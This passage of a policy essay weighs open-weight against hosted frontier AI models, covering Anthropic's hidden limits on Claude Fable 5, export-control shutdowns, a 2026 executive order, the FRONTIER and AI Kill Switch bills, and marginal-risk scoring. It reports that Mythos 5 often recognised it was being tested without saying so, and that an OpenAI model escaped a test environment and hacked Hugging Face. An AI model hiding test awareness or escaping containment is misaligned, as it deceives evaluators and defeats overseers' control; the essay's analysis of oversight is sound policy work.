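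Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would limit it in one of several ways. It could alter the user's request before it reached the model, add a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small number of the model's weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

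Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. In its *System Card* (2026), the company worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how serious this danger was. It also noted that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers reacted angrily within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and said it made Anthropic look "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model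 for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought the frontier would still advance, but power would become more unequal.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a fuller statement. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which had let the company release Fable quickly and with few false alarms.

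The next day Anthropic rewrote the system card. In its apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, would now take over a flagged request, and the user would see a notice. Software using the API would by default receive a refusal with a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, it cited its terms of service and national security. For example, it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

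Konwinski thought the apology missed the point, because telling users about a limit does not settle who should set it. The objection was that the people in charge "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that Anthropic had made a bad decision.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, takes the opposite view of Anthropic's authority. It calls the secrecy a serious mistake but holds that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop others from using its models to build frontier models, even if some are competitive. Companies do not normally have to help their rivals. Konwinski's argument therefore depends on his premise that frontier AI is basic infrastructure, which its owners may not ration as they please.

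His comparisons support that premise but do not all favour open weights. Governments mostly dealt with the power of railways and electricity companies by regulating them. The internet is a better precedent for openness, because its designers published protocols that anyone could use without permission. But a protocol is cheap to write and give away, whereas a frontier model costs billions.

The episode better supports the narrower point that people who use a hosted model have to trust the provider's account of what it is doing. Outsiders learned about the hidden limits because Anthropic disclosed them, and a company that kept quiet might have escaped notice for a long time. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine knows that the developer is not altering it between requests. The developer could have trained a hidden weakness into the weights before publishing them, but everyone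 who downloaded them would have the same file and could keep testing it.

### What researchers can do with the weights

Anthropic's system card also contains an example of research that needs access to a model's internals. The company's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5, the version of the model without Fable's extra safeguards, could tell when it was being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would look safer than it is. Reading Mythos 5's written reasoning was not enough, because the model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

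So they examined the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading a request and writing an answer. Researchers commonly record the activations on examples where the answer is known, and train a small program to recognise the pattern. They can then look for the pattern in new conversations, and suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fairly often recognised that it was being tested or graded, and did not always mention it. Suppressing its awareness of grading during coding tasks changed how it communicated.

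A customer who receives only the model's text cannot run this experiment or check Anthropic's result. With an open-weight model, any university that has suitable hardware can do both. The differences in access affect many kinds of research:

| Research task | Hosted model | Open weights | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | Yes, within the provider's rules | Yes | Yes |
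| Repeat a test on the same version years later | Only while the provider keeps that version | Yes | Yes |
| Read or change activations | Only if the provider allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Remove safeguards to measure dangerous abilities | By arrangement with the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to the training data | Rarely | Only by indirect evidence | Yes |
| Repeat the training with one thing changed | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

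Providers can narrow the gap by giving outsiders more access. Anthropic, for instance, lets some external evaluators test versions of its models without the usual training against harmful answers. But the provider chooses the evaluators and may exclude researchers whose ideas it doesn't welcome.

Researchers use open models heavily. NVIDIA's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026) counts 145 papers at one major conference that build on the company's Nemotron family of open models and datasets. The count is NVIDIA's own, and some of the papers may have needed only the datasets. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

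The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the July letter suggests. Wang's essay in Huxiu notes that programmers can read source code line by line, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Outsiders can test a model, but that does not make it safe. They can learn more by studying its activations than by testing alone, though much less than a programmer learns from source code.

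Corrections also spread less easily for open-weight models than for open-source software. A programmer who finds a bug can propose a short change that other people can read and adopt, but fixing a fault in a model usually requires fine-tuning, which may disturb other behaviour.

### Independence from a provider

A company that builds on a hosted model depends on someone else's decisions about price, acceptable use and availability. Open weights remove much of that dependence.

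The savings can be large. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank mentions a start-up founder who cut a monthly AI bill from $800 to nothing by switching to open models, presumably not counting hardware and electricity. The AI assistant company Lindy moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the open DeepSeek V4 Flash for similar reasons. These are individual examples from a supporter of open models, but they show that an open model is already good enough for some businesses.

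Customers care about a provider's rules as well as its prices. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted their work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's next models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often. A hosted provider can respond to complaints, but Anthropic's customers had to wait almost three months for this change.

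Shutdowns are harder to work around. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) recounts that the government order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using them. Customers abroad could do nothing about it, even though they had done nothing wrong. If they had been running downloaded weights on their own machines, the order could not have switched the model off.

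Open weights can also help protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to rely on a hosted provider's promise not to misuse confidential information. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls such promises "parchment guarantees".

This independence covers the model a user already has, but not the next one. Meta once described open source as a way to "control our own destiny", and later cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. Licences can also limit what users may do. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, while Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

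### Competition

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can host the model and sell access to it. This competition tends to push the price down towards the cost of the computing. If the developer keeps the weights private, it decides who may sell access and can charge whatever customers will pay for a model they cannot get elsewhere.

The gap in published prices can be wide. Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open weight AI* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $0.28 per million written. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. A job that reads ten million tokens and writes two million would cost $1.96 with the DeepSeek model and $200 with Fable. Much of that difference reflects Fable's greater ability, so it overstates the effect of openness. But customers with simple tasks no longer have to pay for ability they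 don't need.

Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs its developer would never have served. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Many are probably near-duplicates or abandoned experiments, but no single company would have tried so many.

The same competition makes it hard to pay for the next model. A rival host has no training costs to recover, so it can charge less than the company that trained the model. AI Frontiers acknowledges that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will publish frontier models, and perhaps only for a time. If so, users would benefit from open weights but depend on the strategy of a few rich companies.

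### Who can use what is published

Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill eighteen Nvidia H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $450,000, before servers and electricity. The model uses only 104 billion weights for any one token, which speeds up the calculation, but the rest must still be available.

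Supporters reply that most people do not need the largest model. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights and would take up about 14 gigabytes in the same format, which is small enough for a good laptop. People who want a bigger model can choose between competing hosts. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Schneider proposes that universities run open-weight models together, and expects such models to suffice for the "vast majority" of teaching and research.

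Small open-weight models suit someone who wants a cheap and private assistant. They are weaker support for the claim that the public can scrutinise frontier AI, because findings about a small model may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

Missing data and code limit scrutiny too. If an open-weight model consistently favours one political party, researchers can measure the bias and perhaps fine-tune it away, but without the training data they may never learn whether the developer intended it. Nithya Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, writes in *From Campus to Community Part 3* (2026) that it is still unsettled whether an "open" model has to include data and code.

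Frank replies that most users do not need to reproduce a model to run it cheaply, check it or adapt it. That is true of most businesses, so the arguments from independence and competition still hold. The objection weakens the argument from inspection more, because finding out why a model behaves as it does often requires material that companies leave out of their releases.

### One developer's decision, binding on everyone

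Konwinski's complaint about Anthropic also applies to companies that publish weights. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, its managers assumed the decision was theirs to make. A hospital in another country that might be attacked with a modified copy had no say. That country's government can't reverse the release, whereas Anthropic could reverse its policy on Fable in a day.

Supporters can answer that publishing at least gives power away, because the developer can no longer use its control of the weights to raise prices, favour friends or hold back a rival. Withholding the weights also imposes a decision on everyone who could have benefited from them but had no say. Both points are fair, but for a hospital, being free to download the model does little to make up for an attack that the model made possible.

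AI Frontiers offers a more promising reply. It proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if there is convincing evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If necessary, governments could require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before releasing a model, share the results with public safety institutes and record their reasons for the release. The developer would still make the final decision unless a government stepped in, and the hospital would still have no vote. But the developer would have to show that it had considered the danger.

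### A public research commons

Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and does not want developers to publish every model regardless of the danger. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution where scientists from many universities and companies could work on frontier AI without joining one of the big labs. He wants governments, philanthropists and willing companies to supply the money, computing power and access to leading models. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* makes a similar case for open models, open data and computing power shared across borders.

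A commons would address several weaknesses of open weights. Researchers could afford to study large models, and they could see the training data and code as well as the weights. A commons would also depend less on one company's willingness to keep giving its models away.

Konwinski has begun to build support for the idea. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that he is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, which he co-founded. On 30 June 2026 the institute brought researchers and company leaders to San Francisco for a meeting called Open Frontier. Heath found the attendees overwhelmingly worried about the concentration of power in the leading labs (*The AI frontier is closing*, 2026).

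Money is the obvious difficulty. Konwinski estimates that a single frontier model costs billions, so his $100 million would pay for less than a tenth of one. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the labs overlook. That might produce excellent science, but not necessarily a model strong enough to free anyone from relying on the labs.

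A commons that trained a frontier model would have to decide whether to publish it. Konwinski does not propose a rule for that decision or name who should make it. Scientists might want to publish, while the governments paying for the computing power might want a veto.

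## The case for letting governments decide

If a developer releases an AI model and criminals use it to shut down a water company, the households that lose their water will have had no say in the release. The case for government authority is that a public body answerable to those households through elections and courts should set the conditions of release.

### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring users $300 million in benefits and cause outsiders $600 million in expected harm. Society would lose $200 million overall. But if lawsuits and a damaged reputation made the developer bear only 5 per cent of the harm, or $30 million, it would still gain $70 million from releasing the model.

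The same reasoning can also support openness. Suppose that publishing another model's weights would bring the public $500 million of benefit and $100 million of harm, but cost the developer $50 million in lost sales. The developer would keep the weights private, even though publishing them would leave society $350 million better off. The argument therefore supports letting governments decide how models are released, but not necessarily restricting release.

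Governments also have practical advantages. They hold classified intelligence about who might misuse a model and how. They can bind competing companies at the same time, so a careful developer does not lose customers to a careless one.

One gap in the argument is that harm crosses borders, while a government answers only to its own citizens. An American official has little electoral reason to care about harm to a hospital in Kenya. National authority therefore gives only some of the people at risk a voice.

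### Testing, licensing, suspension and selection

"Government control of release" can mean several quite different powers:

| Power | What the government does | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Examines a model for dangerous abilities | Works as well as on a hosted model, if it happens before publication |
| Licensing | Forbids release without permission | Can prevent publication, but cannot undo it |
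| Emergency suspension | Orders a company to stop offering a model | Stops the developer, but not other people who have copies |
| Choosing who gets access | Selects or approves users | Has no effect once anyone can download the model |

A person can support one of these four powers and oppose the others without contradiction. Testing alone leaves the decision with the developer, who learns what the government found and can release the model anyway. Testing becomes licensing if the developer has to pass before releasing the model. Choosing who gets access is the most intrusive power, because officials decide which companies and researchers may use the model.

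### The executive order of 2 June

The US government used or moved towards all four powers during 2026, beginning with an order that was voluntary on its face. President Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners. The final order allowed 30, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

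Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The government can therefore get access before even a staged release like Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

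The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for "the development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". "Publication" presumably covers open weights. On paper, the administration had chosen voluntary testing and joint selection of partners, and had rejected mandatory licensing.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It restored them on 1 July, after weeks of negotiation with the administration.

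The directive did not formally contradict the executive order, which says only that its own section creates no licensing power. The Commerce Department was relying on existing export controls. But the directive showed developers that they could not treat the order as a promise.

It was an awkward use of export law. Officials normally use export controls to stop a particular item from reaching a particular country or buyer. A customer who sends questions to Fable receives text, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so it is not obvious that Anthropic has exported the model. The measure was aimed at foreigners, but it left every American customer without the model for 19 days.

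*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the episode in a long history of officials trying to avoid both too little control and too much. Too little can give an adversary military capabilities, while too much does harm that the paper considers just as serious but harder to explain. A hosted AI model makes the balance more difficult because the same service may be useful to a foreign army and to millions of ordinary customers.

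### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

OpenAI accepted limits on its releases before the government imposed any. In June, it said it would restrict new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. It released GPT-5.6 this way but objected to making the arrangement permanent.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government would now also have to approve which partners got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Glasswing and Daybreak. One of them said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those decisions. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

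The executive order told officials to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute the repairs. It does not give the clearinghouse the job of choosing partners, which a different section says developers and the government may do together.

Both accounts could be true. A company may be legally free to refuse but reluctant to do so weeks after the government forced a competitor to switch off its two best models. The Next Web concludes that the government has acquired "de facto distribution authority" without legislation or a regulatory agency, which is a strong claim to base on two anonymous sources. Still, Anthropic has since said that it reviews new applicants for its highest tier of cyber access with the US government, so officials do have some part in the selection.

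### The August framework

The voluntary framework was due at the beginning of August. On 4 August the White House went over it with staff from leading technology companies, but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described its contents, citing three people familiar with the policy. The framework would test the top models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for cybersecurity risks, but would exempt open-weight models.

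There is a case for the open-weight exemption, because open-weight models were less capable than the best hosted ones and the administration did not want to burden American companies that compete with Chinese ones. But a framework could leave out weaker models by setting a capability threshold, which the executive order already provides for. The exemption would then matter only for open-weight models strong enough to cross the threshold, and those are the ones the government would most want to test.

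Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a similar objection. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that the industry campaign against a ban went too far. In its view, open models, like closed ones, pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use, so their developers should also have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

### Why a server is easier to control than a file

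The June shutdown worked because the government had to deal with only one company. The same letter could not have stopped people who were running downloaded copies.

Export law widens this practical difference. The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover most software and information that has been published, which means the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting it on a public website counts as publishing. The regulations therefore generally do not cover weights that anyone may download and share, but they probably do cover weights that a company gives only to approved applicants, as Meta did with the first LLaMA.

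The Biden administration kept this distinction when it wrote a rule specifically for AI models in January 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how the rule created a new control category for the weights of certain closed models and excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the older exclusion for published material does not depend on that rule.

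The exclusion is sensible, within limits. Requiring a licence for a file that is already on thousands of computers would burden honest companies and stop hardly anybody else. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and could disrupt innovation and American influence.

But the exclusion oddly means that a developer may need a licence to sell foreign customers monitored access to a dangerous model, yet may not need one to publish the same model's weights for anyone to download. The administration gave up its best chance to act before publication when it left open-weight models out of its testing framework.

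Governments keep some influence after a model is published. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are the advanced chips that large models need and the cloud companies that rent them out. Controls on those would mostly affect people who run large models at scale, and would do little about a small model on a laptop.

### Two bills in Congress

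On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would replace improvised powers with statutory ones. That week, one of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its co-sponsors included Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

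| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that offer a model through an interface or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Every developer of a sufficiently large model, with more duties for richer ones |
| Models covered | Those that took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
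| Who can issue an emergency order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds for an order | A serious incident has happened | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Length of an order | No stated limit | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Modified copies | No provision | Covered, but only in the hands of the developer and people working with it |
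| Largest civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act is designed for hosted models. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. If an incident occurred, the Secretary could order them to use it. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage.

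A company that only uploads weights would not have these duties, since it offers no hosted service. A big cloud company that earned enough from hosting those weights would have them, even though it hadn't trained the model. The Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the bill's definitions each year, so a later rule might extend further.

The bill's supporters think the power to stop a model would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argued that developers who can control their systems will be able to release them sooner and in riskier settings. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the model involved had started out in a test.

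The FRONTIER Act deals with open weights much more directly. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release creates a need for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had hosted a model for a year might therefore have to publish a new risk report before uploading the weights.

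Emergency orders under the act would apply to versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. The developer therefore could not evade an order by distilling the banned model into a new one. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A programmer in Brazil who had downloaded the weights a month before the order and was working alone could keep using and altering them.

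### What the thresholds miss

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may leave out some of the most capable open-weight models. A common estimate of the operations in a model's main training run is six times the number of weights in use times the number of training tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

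Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. By the same rule, its main training run would have crossed the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Llama 3.1 used. Later training adds to the total, so Kimi K3 may still qualify, but that is far from certain. Officials could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the threshold but not lower it.

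The financial thresholds also favour companies that publish weights. Under the tiers in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish risk reports and disclose critical safety incidents to the government. Annual outside audits would begin at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, a developer would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the middle tier's auditors would check only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

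A company that gives its best model away may earn much less than one that sells access to an equally dangerous model, and so face lighter duties, or none under the Kill Switch Act. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a model could do.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted a House committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September ten members of both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, sent a letter urging House leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A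 day later, Saxena (2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Lieu has since joined the House Democratic leadership as caucus chair. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does not, both bills will lapse in early January and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

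### Testing open and hosted models alike

An older Senate bill would make testing compulsory however a model is released. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

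The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and deploying a model without complying could cost $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill's text, reproduced by Congress.wiki, expressly counts "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system" as deployment. This closes the gap in the August framework, because the government would see an open-weight model while it could still affect the outcome. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

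In July, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory testing. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, goes further and outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

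Under this plan, the government would step in earlier than under most release rules. A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, for instance if thieves steal the weights or it escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did. Controlling training also treats open and hosted models equally, because at that stage no one has decided how to release them. But officials would have to judge a model's dangers before it is finished, with much less evidence than a test of the final version would give them.

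Regulators could use test results to choose how a model is released, as well as whether it is released. Toh and Jain propose in *MAIAM* that regulators administer several tiers of access. The article in Just Security likewise recommends choosing the mode of release according to each model's risks, instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries. A regulator might let a developer publish the weights of a harmless model, require it to offer a riskier one only as a hosted service, and restrict the most dangerous to selected users.

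Tiered rules give officials options between banning a useful model and allowing its release without conditions. They also require officials to make more decisions, any of which could be wrong. Officials might put every model in the strictest tier, because publication is irreversible and the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for withholding a useful model. The rules would need some protection against that.

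### China's authority over its own models

The Chinese government has more power than the American one over many of the strongest open-weight models, because Chinese companies make them. People in China have debated whether to limit downloads of the country's most capable weights. Such a limit could apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot before they upload their next models, which no American rule can do. It would not recall Kimi K3 or other models they have already published.

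A Chinese limit on releasing model weights would weaken a common argument against US restrictions, that Chinese companies will publish comparable models anyway. If Beijing stopped them, American controls would keep capabilities scarce for longer, and foreign universities and businesses would have fewer alternatives. Governments could then hold back frontier weights without any agreement, because each wanted to protect its own advantage.

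### Secrecy and favouritism

The events of 2026 give critics plenty of reason to distrust government discretion. The test for a covered model is classified, and the White House kept the August framework private. The executive order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A software company that isn't chosen might never learn whether officials thought it insecure, overlooked it or preferred a competitor.

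Some secrecy is unavoidable. Publishing a test of hacking ability and its results could help attackers choose models and help developers train for the test. But that is no reason to hide who makes the decision, what standard they apply or how a company can appeal.

Political favouritism is a bigger worry when the same officials can both reward and punish companies. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* warns that under Lieu's bill, the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The problem would remain under any later president. A government might suspend a critic's model for an incident it would overlook at a friendly company, or give its supporters early access to valuable tools. The calls that reportedly preceded the weakening of the May order also suggest that well-connected companies can influence the rules, which is close to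 the charge of regulatory capture.

The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards against this than the 2026 arrangements. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give written reasons for a final order, publish it with any necessary redactions and say what the developer must do to have it lifted. Congress would receive every order within three days. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

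Even so, a developer could wait weeks for a judge. No court could review the first 45-day order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. A company that asked for a hearing on the first day might wait 30 days for the decision, longer than the June shutdown lasted. The Kill Switch Act offers faster but weaker protection. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

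The FRONTIER Act would also forbid any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of June, because the ban depends on the reason for the restriction. An official who wanted to use export controls could cite foreign access or ordinary national security instead, and the developer would have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

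### Small developers

Rules on release can hurt small companies even when lawmakers aim them at large ones. A rich company can absorb a 30-day delay and hire people to deal with several agencies, while a start-up may run out of money. Both House bills include thresholds meant to avoid this. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin as saying the FRONTIER Act concerns "only the handful of companies" at the top.

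The thresholds would spare nearly all small developers from direct regulation. They would give less protection to a small company whose product runs on someone else's hosted model, since suspending the model would take the product down too. To limit this disruption, the Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider milder measures than shutdown, such as slowing a model down or moving essential services to an earlier version.

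Letting the government select partners is harder on small companies than either bill. Officials looking for organisations that protect critical infrastructure will naturally think of the largest ones. The executive order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but it does not guarantee that help.

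### Releases from other countries

A government can control only the companies and people within its reach. Kimi K3 came out in the same week as Gold Eagle and matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. According to The Next Web, David Sacks warned that America could lose the AI race by burdening itself with rules that other countries will ignore.

Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train a frontier model, and many cannot rely entirely on hosted ones, so they will build on whatever open models they can get. An American ban would steer them towards Chinese models. A Lawfare commentary rejects the idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*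 (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs.

These are good arguments against a unilateral American ban on open weights, but they are much weaker against testing. A 30-day test that ends in permission to publish would be unlikely to make users around the world switch to Chinese models. The government would also learn what an American model can do before foreign attackers find out.

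The Lawfare commentary also disputes the idea that America should not regulate AI at home because China will not. A domestic rule achieves less if people can already download a foreign model with the same ability, and the same is true of a developer's decision to withhold a model.

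## How long withholding a model keeps its capabilities scarce

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until somebody else publishes an equally good model. Recent estimates of how long that takes range from about three to ten months. A developer that withholds its weights can give defenders a head start no longer than this delay. Supporters of open weights can cite a short delay as evidence that withholding is futile, though it also means that the public does not have to wait long for an open model. The delay also limits what a national rule can achieve while companies abroad keep publishing.

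Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that nobody can now reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users. That is probably right in the long run, but a few months' delay can still matter a great deal if people use it to fix software.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release, on which NTIA based its 2024 advice, is the expected harm if the developer releases the model, minus the expected harm if it does not:

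marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

The second term, the baseline, is above zero because attackers already have other tools. Two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk because they use different baselines.

Test scores from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show how much the baseline matters. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre ran ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, scored 57.2 per cent. Suppose Anthropic had published its weights in early July 2026:

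| Baseline | Baseline score | What publishing Mythos Preview would add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 57.2 points |
| Best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 35.8 points |
| Best publicly available hosted model tested, GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 16.5 points |

The right baseline depends on the attacker. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its external safeguards turned off, so the last row applies only to attackers who can get past them. Other attackers are limited to GLM-5.2 and would gain more from the release. The "no AI" row is relevant to the danger of AI in general, but it is a poor guide to a single release, because withholding one model does not remove the others. Test scores also don't measure harm directly, and the last few points may matter most if they separate crashing a browser from hijacking a computer.

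Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If ten open-weight models in a row each score three points more than the last, no single release adds much, but together they add 30 points. A regulator that looked only at marginal risk might never find a release worth stopping, so it would also need a limit on total danger.

A good baseline includes both existing models and those that other companies are about to publish. Estimating it therefore requires some idea of how quickly open-weight models catch up.

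### Measurements of the capability gap

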